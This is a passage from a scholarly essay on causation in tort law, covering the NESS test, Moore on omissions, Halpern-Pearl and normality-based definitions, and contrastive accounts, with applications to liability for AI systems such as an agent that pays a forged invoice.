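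They agree on the facts, the laws and the test, but disagree about how to describe a spill. Wright argues that it makes no physical difference which factory supplied which litre, and that the law can later excuse a factory on policy grounds if its contribution was trivial. This seems right for chemicals mixed in a river. But he has had to defend a way of describing the conditions that the test did not supply.

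Fumerton and Kress (2001) raise another objection in *Causation and the Law*. They doubt that Wright can deal with pre-emption without circularity. In one of Wright's examples, a collapsed bridge blocks a ship, and a second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Wright says the second collapse did not cause the delay because the ship never reached it. Yet the second collapse, together with a ship below it and no other route, is enough to guarantee that the ship won't arrive. To exclude the second bridge, Wright needs a kind of sufficiency that involves actually causing the delay, but causation is what he set out to define. This is a serious problem for a philosopher, but a court trying the poisoner can probably tolerate the circularity, because a pathologist can say how far the poison had got without defining causation.

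Fumerton and Kress also imagine a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, which happens to go off after five minutes. Nothing guaranteed an explosion, so planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set, although it obviously caused the damage. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but it would fail if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to go off ten minutes later. Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the harm. Wright rejects this because anything that merely increased the risk would then be a cause. Software that picks its output partly by chance raises the same difficulty.

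Absences cause more trouble in practice. When a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, his failure leads to the collision only because nobody else stepped in. The set of conditions sufficient for the collision must therefore include the fact that Bill Gates was not monitoring the switchman, so Gates's absence is as much a NESS condition as the switchman's failure. Wright answers that a court need only examine conditions that were legally wrongful, and Gates had no duty to be there. Fumerton and Kress largely accept this answer.

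That answer settles which absence the court should examine, but not exactly what was missing. Suppose a railway crossing has no warning sign. Deleting a fire from a list of conditions leaves a list without a fire, but deleting "no sign" leaves a list that doesn't mention signs. The remaining conditions guarantee a collision only if it would have happened with any sign. Read literally, the test therefore makes the missing sign a cause if some enormous flashing sign would have stopped the driver, even though the law required only a small board. To avoid this, we have to specify the board and ask what the driver would have done on seeing it, which means we are again choosing a replacement.

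Wright and Puppe once disagreed about cases where either of two absences would have made a safeguard fail, but they now hold that the cause is whichever first irrevocably guaranteed the failure. In the case of the leased car, the brakes were missing before the driver needed the pedal. On this view, unless someone could still have repaired them in time, the company was a cause of the collision and the driver was not, although the Alabama court did not hold the company liable.

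Under this rule, the employer in *McWilliams* is arguably a cause too, because the steel erector could not have worn a belt when there were none on site. The employer's best defence would then be the "no worse off" limit. But that limit requires near certainty, and the judges found only that the steel erector very probably would not have worn a belt even if one had been provided.

The NESS test has a clearer advantage when someone acts on information. Wright and Puppe say the information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of that decision, even if there were other reasons. Nobody has to predict what the person would have decided without it. If a doctor read an AI system's recommendation and gave it weight, the recommendation would have contributed to the doctor's decision. A warning that the system never gave is different, because the doctor had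 nothing to consider.

### Moore on omissions

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, also holds that causation is a natural relation, but he denies that omissions can be causes, because an omission is only the absence of an act. On his view, if a lifeguard stays in his chair while a swimmer drowns, the water kills the swimmer and the lifeguard does not cause the death. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, says Moore treats each instance of causation as basic, with no need to refer to causal laws, and allows causation to come in degrees.

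*For What Must We Pay?* (Moore, 2003) examines the common belief that we breach our basic obligations only by making the world worse than it would have been without our actions. *Moore, Causation, Counterfactuals, and Responsibility* (Fumerton, 2003) reports Moore's conclusion that counterfactuals cannot define causation but may still be critical to legal responsibility. For omissions, Moore replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, so the lifeguard is liable because he had a duty to act and the swimmer would have lived if he had acted.

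The best evidence for this view is that courts hold both fire-starters liable, but usually hold nobody liable when two omissions were each enough for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on causation in the law, which Moore wrote, adds that if one of the sufficient absences was natural, courts never hold the human omitter liable. Moore's theory predicts these results, though not the exceptional cases in which courts hold people liable for omissions that made no difference. Each fire burned the house, so each fire-starter caused the loss, but an omission counts only through the difference it made, and when two omissions were each enough, neither made any. Wright applies one test to acts and omissions, so he has to find some other explanation for the courts' reluctance. (Moore chose the cases for the entry, and admits to considerable selectivity.)

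Wright replies that law and ordinary life routinely treat omissions as causes, and that Moore, who relies on intuition elsewhere, rejects it here. He and Puppe argue that absences are essential to every causal process involving human action. Beheading, for example, kills partly by stopping blood from reaching the brain. If absences can't be part of a causal chain, it seems the axeman did not cause the death. Alexander (2011) likewise finds in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law* that replacing causation with counterfactual dependence for omissions and preventions gives counterintuitive results.

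The dispute over omissions matters in AI cases because so many of the alleged wrongs are failures to test a model, add a safeguard or warn users. On Moore's view, none of these failures causes anything, and liability depends entirely on what would have happened if the developer had done its duty. The court must therefore choose which test, safeguard or warning to imagine and decide how everyone would have responded to it. Moore himself, in his entry, criticizes the counterfactual test as vague on these points.

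Although releasing the system is an act, suing over the release wouldn't avoid the problem. If the release was negligent only because nobody had tested the system, the claimant must normally still show that testing would have made a difference.

Moore's entry notes that someone who prevents a lifeguard from saving a swimmer often counts as having caused the drowning, but a lifeguard who merely sits there does not. An AI system that tells a professional there is no need to check looks more like the person holding the lifeguard back, and one that fails to raise an alarm looks more like the lifeguard who sits there. Many systems do both with the same output. Even if a system is treated as having prevented a check, liability may not follow, because courts mostly refuse liability for blocking a rescue that would have failed anyway.

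## The normality view: compare with what is typical or required

The NESS test counts oxygen as a cause of a house fire, because the fire needed oxygen as much as it needed a match. Hardly anyone would call the oxygen a cause. Hart and Honoré, who used an early version of the test, added a second stage that separates causes from mere conditions. They argued that ordinary people already make this distinction, that we can state the principles behind it, and that judges who appeal to "common sense" about causation may be relying on those principles.

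Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two main principles in Hart and Honoré's work. The first is abnormality. A cause departs from the way things usually go, as a short circuit or a lightning strike does. The second is choice, which favors treating a voluntary human act as the cause of what the person meant to bring about. Everything else the harm depended on is background. A failure to act can also be a cause, such as not turning on the lights when driving in the dark.

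What is normal depends on the setting and on who is asking. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, oxygen may well be the cause of a fire. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India. A peasant takes the government's policy for granted and blames the drought, while an international food authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves, which stands out when India is compared with other countries.

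The choice principle can also remove an earlier cause. Suppose Anne carelessly spills petrol. If Bob then carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's carelessness is a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette in out of malice, Hart and Honoré say that it isn't. (A court today would deal with Bob under proximate cause, which is where Summers places both principles. The fire still wouldn't have happened but for the spill.)

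Most legal scholars have rejected this approach. Jane Stapleton, a torts scholar, called the judges' common sense an "empty slogan". Lipton is more sympathetic but thinks requiring causes to be abnormal excludes too much. It is normal for old people to die, and many die of pneumonia, but pneumonia is still the cause of those deaths. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a wife blames her husband's indigestion on parsnips, supposedly because parsnips are unusual for him. Lipton replies that they would explain the indigestion even if he ate them with every meal. So a thing can be a cause without being abnormal, although its abnormality may be why people mention it.

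Philosophers and computer scientists have since put normality inside a formal definition of causation, where it has a narrower job.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and made it simpler. All three versions apply to a structural causal model. In the modified version, a fact or combination of facts $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

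1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
2. There is a set of variables $W$, possibly empty, and a different value $x'$, such that $\varphi$ does not happen if we change $X$ to $x'$ and hold every variable in $W$ at its actual value $w$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant parts from a cause. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, we don't want "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" to count as a cause as well.

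When $W$ is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is a cause under this definition. The definition also includes causes that the but-for test misses. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle without it, whatever we hold at its actual value.

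Tort law's rule would not allow this, because under that rule Billy's rock could still hit the bottle. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we can keep some things from responding, but only by holding them at their actual values.

The 2001 and 2005 versions were more permissive, because they also let us set the variables in $W$ to values they never had. To keep almost anything from counting as a cause, they also required that the outcome still happen when $X$ is back at its actual value and $W$ is at its imagined values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. This check rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If we imagine Suzy not throwing, whether the bottle breaks does depend on Billy's throw. But once we restore the fact that his rock didn't hit, the bottle survives even though he threw.

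The 2005 version made the check stricter because of an example about a prisoner. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, A is a cause of the death because we may imagine B shooting and C not shooting, and the death then depends on A. The 2005 version requires the outcome to happen even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we imagine only that C doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A is not a cause. Under the modified version, we may not imagine B shooting at all, so the problem doesn't arise.

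The versions also disagree about overdetermination. In the forest fire example, lightning ($L$) and a dropped match ($M$) were each enough to start the fire, so $F = \max(L, M)$. Under the earlier versions, we may set $M$ to 0. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Under the modified version, if we hold $M$ fixed, it has to stay at 1, and the fire happens even without the lightning. The same reasoning applies to the match, so neither is a cause alone. But removing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is *part* of a cause.

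Halpern thinks this is arguably an advantage, since the modified version distinguishes this fire from one that needed both lightning and a match, where each is a cause in its own right. He also suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause will often be part of a cause in his sense. A court using the definition would therefore have to accept being part of a cause as enough for liability, or both fire-starters would again escape liability.

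The leased car with no brakes has the same equation, so each version of the definition gives the same answer for it. The missing brakes and the unpressed pedal are each a cause under the earlier versions and part of a cause under the modified one. Courts usually treat the two cases differently, so no definition that uses only the equations can explain their decisions.

### Same equations, different verdicts

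Two cases can have equations that differ only in their labels, yet most people give different verdicts in the two cases about what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) call this the problem of isomorphism in *Graded Causation and Defaults*.

Their most instructive pair involves poison. In the first story, an assassin poisons a man's drink ($A = 1$), and a backup would have done it otherwise ($B = 1 - A$). The man dies if either of them acts:

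$$D = \max(A, B)$$

If we hold fixed that the backup did nothing, the death depends on the assassin, which gives the intuitive answer that the assassin is a cause.

In the second story, two bodyguards fake a rescue. The first puts an antidote in the drink ($A = 1$). The second waits until the antidote is in and then adds the poison ($P = A$). The man survives if there is antidote or no poison:

$$S = \max(A, 1 - P)$$

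If we hold fixed that the second bodyguard added poison, the man's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under all three versions. Most people disagree, though by no means all. Without the antidote there would have been no poison to survive. But if we write $B$ for $1 - P$, the equations are the same as in the first story, so a definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote like the assassin.

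In a simpler case, known as bogus prevention, an assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equation is the same as in the forest fire case. The antidote counts as a cause of survival under the earlier versions and as part of a cause under the modified version.

In 2005, Halpern and Pearl tried to handle such cases by letting the modeller rule out some imagined settings as "farfetched". Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that this fails unless the modeller judges what is farfetched by comparing the imagined events with what actually happened.

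People also disagree about single cases. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them. Nobody disputes this, but some philosophers say the neighbour's inaction caused the flowers' death and others say it didn't.

### Hitchcock's defaults

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed one way to draw the missing distinction in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007). He gives each variable a default value, which is the value we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause, and one or more deviant values. A default can involve activity. In Newtonian physics, an object keeps its velocity by default, and a working digestive system keeps working by default. The default can also depend on the starting state,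 so a living man stays alive by default, but Lazarus, once dead, stays dead by default. For human actions, Hitchcock's rule of thumb is that keeping still is the default and voluntary movement is deviant.

He then looks at the network made up of the cause, the effect and everything on the paths between them. This network is *self-contained* if each variable in it that depends on others in the network takes its default value whenever those others do, while variables outside the network stay at their actual values. In a self-contained network, Hitchcock says, our judgments of causation closely follow the but-for test. In other networks, the test can mislead us.

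Hitchcock works this out for a bodyguard who withholds an antidote from a poisoned man, and the flower case has the same equation. If we take cool weather, not watering and living flowers as the defaults, the network from weather to flowers is self-contained, because the flowers would have lived in cool weather. The hot weather is therefore a cause. The network from neighbour to flowers is not self-contained, because the neighbour did the default thing and the flowers still died, which can't be explained without mentioning the heat. Hitchcock calls this "parasitic dependence", since the neighbour's inaction mattered only because something else was already killing the flowers. He declines to say whether it is real causation.

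The account handles the fake rescue well. If the first bodyguard had done nothing, the second would have done nothing either and the man would have lived, so the network is self-contained. His survival didn't depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. In the case of the assassin with a backup, however, the network is not self-contained, and Hitchcock has to fall back on other theories. He also leaves omissions undecided, which limits how much his account can help with a developer who failed to test or warn. He suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind our judgments of causation, so he probably wouldn't regard these gaps as failures.

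### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock replace the two-way split between default and deviant with a ranking. A *world* assigns a value to every variable in the model except the outside factors that set the starting values. They add a normality ordering to the model, written $s \succeq s'$, meaning that world $s$ is at least as normal as world $s'$. If $s'$ is also at least as normal as $s$, the two are equally normal ($s \equiv s'$). If it is not, $s$ is strictly more normal ($s \succ s'$). The ordering can also leave two worlds unranked, which is different from ranking them as equal. A model with a normality ordering is called an *extended* causal model.

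The ordering does two jobs. Recall that the second condition of the definition requires an imagined course of events in which the outcome doesn't happen, called a witness. In an extended model, the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. The ordering also grades causes. A factor can have several witnesses, and the more normal its best witness is, the more willing we should be to call it a cause. (Halpern and Hitchcock build this on the 2005 definition, but Halpern later noted that it applies to the modified one without change.)

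The witness for the match is a world with oxygen, no lit match and no fire, which is ordinary. The witness for the oxygen is a world in which someone lights a match in an airless room. That world is much less normal than what happened, so the oxygen isn't a cause. In the oxygen-free laboratory the ranking changes, and the oxygen can be a cause. This is Hart and Honoré's distinction, now with a stated rule for drawing it.

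For the flowers, let $H$ be 1 if the weather is hot, $W$ be 1 if the neighbour waters them and $D$ be 1 if they die:

$$D = H \times (1 - W)$$

Three worlds matter, with their values in the order $(H, W, D)$:

- the actual world, $a = (1, 0, 1)$
- the cool world, $c = (0, 0, 0)$, which is the witness for the weather
- the watered world, $w = (1, 1, 0)$, which is the witness for the neighbour

Both the weather and the neighbour pass the but-for test, so without an ordering both are causes. Halpern and Hitchcock sort philosophers into four groups by their view of omissions and give an ordering for each. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them secondary status, while David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer treat them as genuine causes. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

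| View of omissions | Ordering | Hot weather | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | $c \succ a \succ w$ | Cause | Not a cause |
| Secondary causes | $c \succ w \succeq a$ | Better cause | Weaker cause |
| Genuine causes | $c \equiv w$, both at least as normal as $a$ | Cause | Equally good cause |
| Depends on duty | $w \succeq a$ only if the neighbour should have watered | Cause | Cause only if there was a duty or expectation |

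In the first row, not acting is always more normal than acting, so a world in which the neighbour waters the flowers is less normal than the actual one and can't serve as a witness. In the third row, the neighbour is as much a cause as the weather, but so is every other neighbour who could have watered the flowers. The fourth row avoids this. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, a world in which they did is at least as normal as one in which they didn't. Nobody expected the other neighbours to water them, so worlds in which they did are less normal.

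Halpern and Hitchcock applied the same reasoning to a hospital with 100 doctors in their earlier paper on modelling. One doctor is assigned to a patient, Billy, and forgets to treat him, though any of the other 99 could have stepped in. They rank each world by how abnormal it is: 1 if the assigned doctor treats Billy, 2 if nobody does, and 3 if a different doctor does. The assigned doctor's omission is a cause because its witness, ranked 1, is more normal than the actual world, ranked 2. The other doctors' omissions are not causes because their witnesses, ranked 3, are less normal than the actual world. Wright would not hold the other 99 responsible either, but he regards their omissions as causes that the law can ignore.

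The ordering also handles bogus prevention. The actual world contains an unusual antidote and the witness contains an unusual poisoning, and neither world is clearly more normal than the other. The witness therefore fails, and the antidote is not a cause. For the fake rescue, Halpern and Hitchcock also rank how the second bodyguard's conduct responds to his colleague's. Adding poison regardless of whether the antidote is in is murderous, and less normal than the deceitful act of adding it only afterwards. The witness fails because it requires him to add the poison regardless. This suggests a sensible limit on holding people's conduct fixed, because someone who carries on exactly as before after their reason for acting has gone may be a much stranger person than the one who actually acted.

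Normality can't rule out every mistaken cause, though. Halpern describes an engineer who switches a train from the left track to the right when both are obstructed, so the train doesn't arrive. The earlier versions of the definition let us imagine the left track clear, which makes the switch look like a cause of the train's failure to arrive. The normality ordering can't rule this out, because a clear track is more normal than an obstructed one. The modified definition does rule it out, because the left track was not in fact clear.

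Grading lets us apply the theory to proximate cause. Halpern and Hitchcock return to Anne's petrol and Bob's cigarette, and assume that Bob's carelessness is less abnormal than Anne's negligence, which is less abnormal than malice. Anne's negligence is therefore the better cause if Bob was careless, because it has the more normal witness, but Bob's malice is the better cause if he was malicious. Hart and Honoré's rule points in the same direction, but under their rule Bob's malice means Anne is no longer a cause, while on the graded theory she is still a cause but ranks lower. A judge who has to give a yes-or-no answer would need a cut-off, which the theory doesn't supply.

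### Whose idea of normal?

"Normal" can mean common, morally right, permitted by the rules, or working as designed. Halpern and Hitchcock include all of these senses, which can conflict. If most drivers on a road break the speed limit, speeding there is common but against the rules.

They reply that people slide easily between these senses and often use one as a stand-in for another, and that experiments have found several kinds of norm affecting causal judgments. They admit that this habit can do harm, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, apparently because most people were right-handed. They claim only to offer a framework in which people can state their orderings and argue about them, not to have found the correct ordering. That is a fair aim for philosophers, but it doesn't tell a judge which row of the flowers table to use.

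The choice of variables gives the modeller even more freedom, as Halpern's own treatment of the forest fire shows. In the simple model, under the modified definition, the match is part of a cause. Suppose we add a variable, $N$, which is 1 if the match fell and there was no lightning, and write the fire as $F = \max(L, N)$. The model is still accurate, because there is a fire in exactly the same circumstances as before. But $N$ was actually 0. If we hold it there and remove the lightning, the fire disappears, so the lightning is a cause by itself and the match is not even part of one, which could help an arsonist's defence. If we instead use three variables, for lightning alone, match alone and both together, the match becomes a full cause.

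Halpern regards this as a strength, because he thinks someone who puts only $N$ in the model has signalled that they care only about the lightning's role in starting the fire. I don't think a court could accept that, since the parties care about different things and the arsonist shouldn't get to choose. Halpern and Hitchcock's earlier paper gives the better reply. A lawyer can fairly attack any one model if the verdict keeps changing as we add relevant variables, but we have a strong reason to trust a verdict that settles. They had no general account of when that happens. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* offers a rival theory whose causal claims never have to be withdrawn when someone adds variables.

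Many lawyers will worry more about blame, because if breaking a norm makes someone more of a cause, a finding of causation partly repeats a finding of fault. Wright wants courts to avoid this mixing of fact and policy, as do Stapleton and the others whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls causal minimalists.

Halpern and Hitchcock largely accept the description but deny that it is a problem. They say that anyone who wants objectivity should look to the equations. In their view, actual causation is a more specialised idea that we use after the event to decide who or what was responsible, so norms unsurprisingly come into it. They add that a lawyer who relies on an ordering has to defend it with reasons. They also accept that a norm is usable here only if we can tell whether someone broke it before we know what they caused, which rules out a norm such as "Don't cause problems".

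In an ordinary negligence case, the dispute may matter less than it seems. By the time a court reaches causation, it has usually found or assumed a breach. If legal standards determine which worlds count as more normal, a world in which the defendant complied is more normal than the actual one, so a breach that passes the but-for test will nearly always pass the normality condition too. The ordering of worlds matters more when a court compares the defendant with someone else who also behaved badly. The worse-behaved party then looks like the bigger cause, and if the court also divides damages according to fault, it may count the same fault twice.

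### Normality when the system is new

Suppose a company gives a newly released AI agent control of its payments, and in the second week the agent pays a forged invoice. A clerk would probably have questioned the invoice. Nobody has yet counted how often agents like this one pay forged invoices, and companies have no settled custom about which payments a person should approve.

We could compare the agent with the clerk, with other companies' agents, with its own first week, or with what the developer promised. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a similar unresolved question about people: whether causal judgments depend on what is typical for the individual or for their group. With a person, we at least know roughly what the group is. An AI agent could be grouped with bookkeepers or with accounting software. Its developer may also replace it with a new version before anyone has enough data to say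 what was typical of the old one.

Under the formal theory, this lack of data can affect whether the agent's payment counts as a cause of the loss. In the actual world the agent pays, and in the witness it queries the invoice and the company keeps its money. The payment can be a cause if we call the two worlds equally normal, but not if we say we can't compare them, even though it plainly passes the but-for test. So the answer could depend on whether a court that knows very little about AI agents says "equally normal" or "we can't tell". I think this is a good reason not to apply the condition to a new system until there is some norm to apply.

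A prescriptive norm could fill the gap sooner than statistics could. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. If the belt was weaker than the law required, it can be a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme forces, people would blame the circumstances of the accident. A regulator or a contract could set a standard for the agent too, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it sends any payment to a new bank account. We could check whether the agent had broken that rule without first deciding what caused the loss.

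Without such a rule, the developer's own description of the product may become the norm, which would give developers a reason to promise very little. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a version of this problem with Halpern and Hitchcock. He asked whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence, as when the homeowner asks a neighbour whom everyone knows to be unreliable to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that the neighbour would be no less to blame morally, but that people might see the neighbour as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing that neighbour. By the same reasoning, a developer that openly sells an unreliable agent might seem less of a cause than one whose agent rarely fails, and the company that bought the unreliable agent might seem more of a cause.

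What is normal will also change as people get used to these systems. Hart and Honoré observed that normality is "very often an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". In the first month, an employee who lets the agent's payments through without reading them is doing something unusual. After two years without a problem, the whole office may be doing it, and on a purely statistical ordering the same failure to check would then count as a background condition.

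## The contrastive view: state what the conduct is being compared with

A comparison with what is normal can change without anyone deciding to change it. One precaution is to write the comparison into the causal claim itself. Most people think of such a claim as having two parts, a cause and an effect. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer gives it four:

$$c \text{ rather than } c^* \text{ caused } e \text{ rather than } e^*$$

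Here $c$ is what happened and $c^*$ is a particular thing that could have happened in its place, while $e$ is the actual outcome and $e^*$ an alternative one. Take the speeding driver again, with the pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. Driving at 40 rather than 30 caused the car to hit the pedestrian rather than stop in time. Driving at 40 rather than 38 did not, because from 38 mph the car would still have needed about 33 metres. Someone who says only that "the speed caused the accident" could mean either. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes two simpler versions, one with a contrast only for the cause and one with a contrast only for the effect.)

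Schaffer's test slightly changes the but-for test. As quoted in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015), the four-part claim is "typically" true if $e^*$ would have happened had $c^*$ happened. The claim already names what replaces the cause, so nobody has to imagine the cause vanishing.

Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts already reason contrastively without saying so. They compare the breach with lawful conduct, and the damage with a better outcome for the plaintiff. He suggests replacing the usual but-for formula with "if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate."

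Weber and De Bal discuss two of his examples. In the first, a lifeguard naps on duty and a boy drowns. The nap caused the drowning if it is compared with watching the water, but not if it is compared with leaving to smoke a cigarette. Only the first comparison is useful in court, because leaving to smoke would also have been a breach. In the second, Jones, who has no medical licence, operates on Smith, and Smith dies. Whether Jones made things worse depends on what would otherwise have happened to Smith, who might have lived another forty years or died the same day.

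This is a plausible description of ordinary negligence cases, and it is close to Robertson's four steps. It also avoids the NESS test's problem with a missing sign, since anyone making the claim has to name the sign that should have been there. But the case of the two fires is still just as hard. The word "typically" allows for an exception, but the view doesn't provide one.

### Broadbent's division of labour

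Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, uses contrasts to separate the legal part of the causal question from the factual part. Against Wright, he points out that courts choose which causal test to apply and sometimes change their minds, so a change in the law can change the finding on "factual" causation even when the facts are the same.

His solution borrows from Lipton's work on explanation. Suppose someone arrives late for a meeting. The late train explains why they were late rather than on time, but their last step through the door doesn't, because they would have taken that step either way. An explanation has to include a difference between what happened and the alternative, which Lipton and Broadbent call the *foil*. People can choose whichever foil interests them, but once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact whether the late train is a difference between that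 foil and what happened.

Broadbent proposes the same arrangement for courts. The law sets the appropriate foil, a course of events in which the claimant does not suffer the harm. The court then uses evidence to decide whether the defendant's breach is a difference between that foil and what happened. Being such a difference is necessary for causation but not sufficient. When a car swerves into someone, for example, its tyres also get slightly hotter than they would have in the foil, but that extra heat does not cause the injury.

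His main example is about Jane, who is walking home from the pub very drunk. In the imagined legal system, being that drunk on the pavement is automatically a breach of duty to other road users. Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her, and he claims that her breach contributed to the damage. If Jane had stayed in the pub, there would have been no collision. If she had been sober and in the same place, the car would still have hit her. Both alternatives would have been lawful, but the but-for test gives a different answer for each.

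Broadbent resolves this with a restriction on foils. An appropriate foil contains only "the mere meeting of the defendant's duty of care", and doesn't require the defendant to meet it in one particular way. Richard's foil needs Jane to comply by staying off the street, so the law should reject it. Richard can't make the same complaint about a foil in which he doesn't swerve. (He could have avoided swerving by having a stroke five seconds earlier, but Broadbent excludes gratuitous departures from the facts.)

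The restriction also explains a real case, *The Empire Jamaica*. Shipowners hired an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. The court found that the breach had not caused the damage, because the pilot was generally competent and a licence would not have kept him awake. Schaffer had earlier said of this case that sending the ship out without licensed officers rather than with them made no difference. Broadbent agrees, but objects that the owners could also have obeyed the law by keeping the ship in port, which would have prevented the crash. Schaffer's account doesn't explain why the right comparison is sailing with licensed officers rather than staying in port.

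Schaffer gave Broadbent a counterexample in which a fraudulent doctor stumbles on an effective technique unknown to medicine, and the patient dies a month later than she would have with conventional treatment. The fraud is a difference between what happened and the lawful course, so Broadbent's condition seems to make the doctor a cause of harm. Broadbent accepts that the doctor caused her to die a month later, but says the claim would fail because dying later is not damage. On Schaffer's formula, the claim fails at the causal stage, because lawful treatment would not have given her a better fate. The doctor is not liable on either account, but Broadbent's keeps the judgment about which outcome is better out of the causal question, which suits his purpose.

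More seriously, his restriction lets claimants use a foil only if it doesn't select among the ways the defendant could have complied. In effect, they have to show that every ordinary way of complying would have prevented the harm. That seems right for the sleeping pilot, but much less attractive when the defendant could have complied by taking either of two precautions, one good and one weak, and took neither.

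### When the law allows more than one thing

The law often leaves a choice. In *Saks v. Ng*, a New Jersey court held that a doctor could reasonably have chosen either of two methods of anaesthesia for an eye operation. The doctor had used one of them and so was not liable when the patient went blind. Now suppose a doctor uses neither method, and only one of them would have saved the patient's sight.

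Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this problem causal underdetermination. A single but-for inquiry gives two answers, one that the negligent defendant probably caused the injury and another that they probably didn't. Unlike overdetermination, it doesn't need a second sufficient cause. The parties may agree about everything that happened but disagree about which lawful course to imagine. The answers contradict each other only if the claimant's chance of escaping harm would have been above 50% with one course and below 50% with the other. If one precaution would have given the claimant a 60% chance and the other an 80% chance, the claimant wins with either.

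Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, reaches a similar point from philosophy. Northcott lets $c^*$ be a set of alternatives and finds that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all of them or none of them would have made the relevant difference. Weber and De Bal give an example from genetics. Guinea pigs with the gene pairs *BB* and *Bb* are black, and those with *bb* are white. A white animal would have been black with either of the other pairs, so we can say that its genes made it white. A *BB* animal would have been white with *bb* but still black with *Bb*, so we can't say whether having *BB* made it black until we specify the alternative. The same problem arises when a defendant could have complied in two ways, only one of which would have prevented the harm.

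Gilboa argues that courts tend to mistake this for a simple failure to prove causation, which lets negligent defendants escape liability. Defendants can also exploit it by waiting until trial to name whichever lawful course would have helped the claimant least.

Gilboa's example of the practice is *Castro v. San Diego Gas & Electric Co.*, a California appeal. The court relied on an earlier decision that if the defence rebuts one theory of negligence for lack of causation, "it matters not that another theory of negligence is not so rebutted". She reads "theory of negligence" as the courts' term for a reasonable course the defendant could have taken. On that reading, a defendant who skipped two adequate precautions need only show that one of them would not have prevented the harm.

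The phrase can also mean a separate allegation of breach. On that reading, the rule would be bizarre as a rule of proof, because a driver who was both speeding and drunk could escape liability by showing that being sober would have made no difference. It makes more sense as a rule about when to disturb a jury's decision. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes a 2015 California decision under which "the verdict will stand" if the defence has rebutted one theory. An appeal court that applies such a rule may only be declining to guess which theory the jury rejected. So *Castro* is weaker evidence than it first appears that claimants must defeat every lawful alternative at trial.

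Other courts have been less favorable to defendants. Gilboa cites *Morris v. Mark IV Construction Co.*, where New York judges held that a defendant could not raise an issue for trial by arguing about what would have happened if it had offered any of the safety measures the law required.

### A lifeguard or a sign

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* is the clearest case because a statute set out the alternatives. In June 1961, Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. Nobody saw it happen. California law required the owner of a pool like this one to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there wasn't one. The motel had done neither. It had also ignored rules about depth markings, rescue poles and emergency telephone numbers.

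The motel argued that the missing sign had made no difference, because the father and son were alone at the pool and could see that there was no lifeguard. The family replied that an owner who had provided neither of the things required should not be judged as if it had left out only the sign. The jury found for the motel.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1969), a majority of the California Court of Appeal let the verdict stand, although they thought the family had proved negligence "to the hilt". They said they might well have accepted the family's argument about the lifeguard, but the family's own lawyers had asked the trial judge to read the jury the statute with both alternatives, a lifeguard or a sign. That allowed the defence to argue from the sign.

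The family also suggested a third lawful course, which was to close the pool. A regulation said that no pool should be open unless it met all the requirements, and nobody could have drowned in a closed pool. The judges saw that this comparison would prove causation in every case, whatever the violation. They likened it to blaming a driver with substandard brakes for a head-on crash with a car that had swerved across the centre line a split second earlier. The driver should not have been on the road, but the brakes had nothing to do with the crash. Keeping the ship in port in *The Empire Jamaica* is the same kind of comparison.

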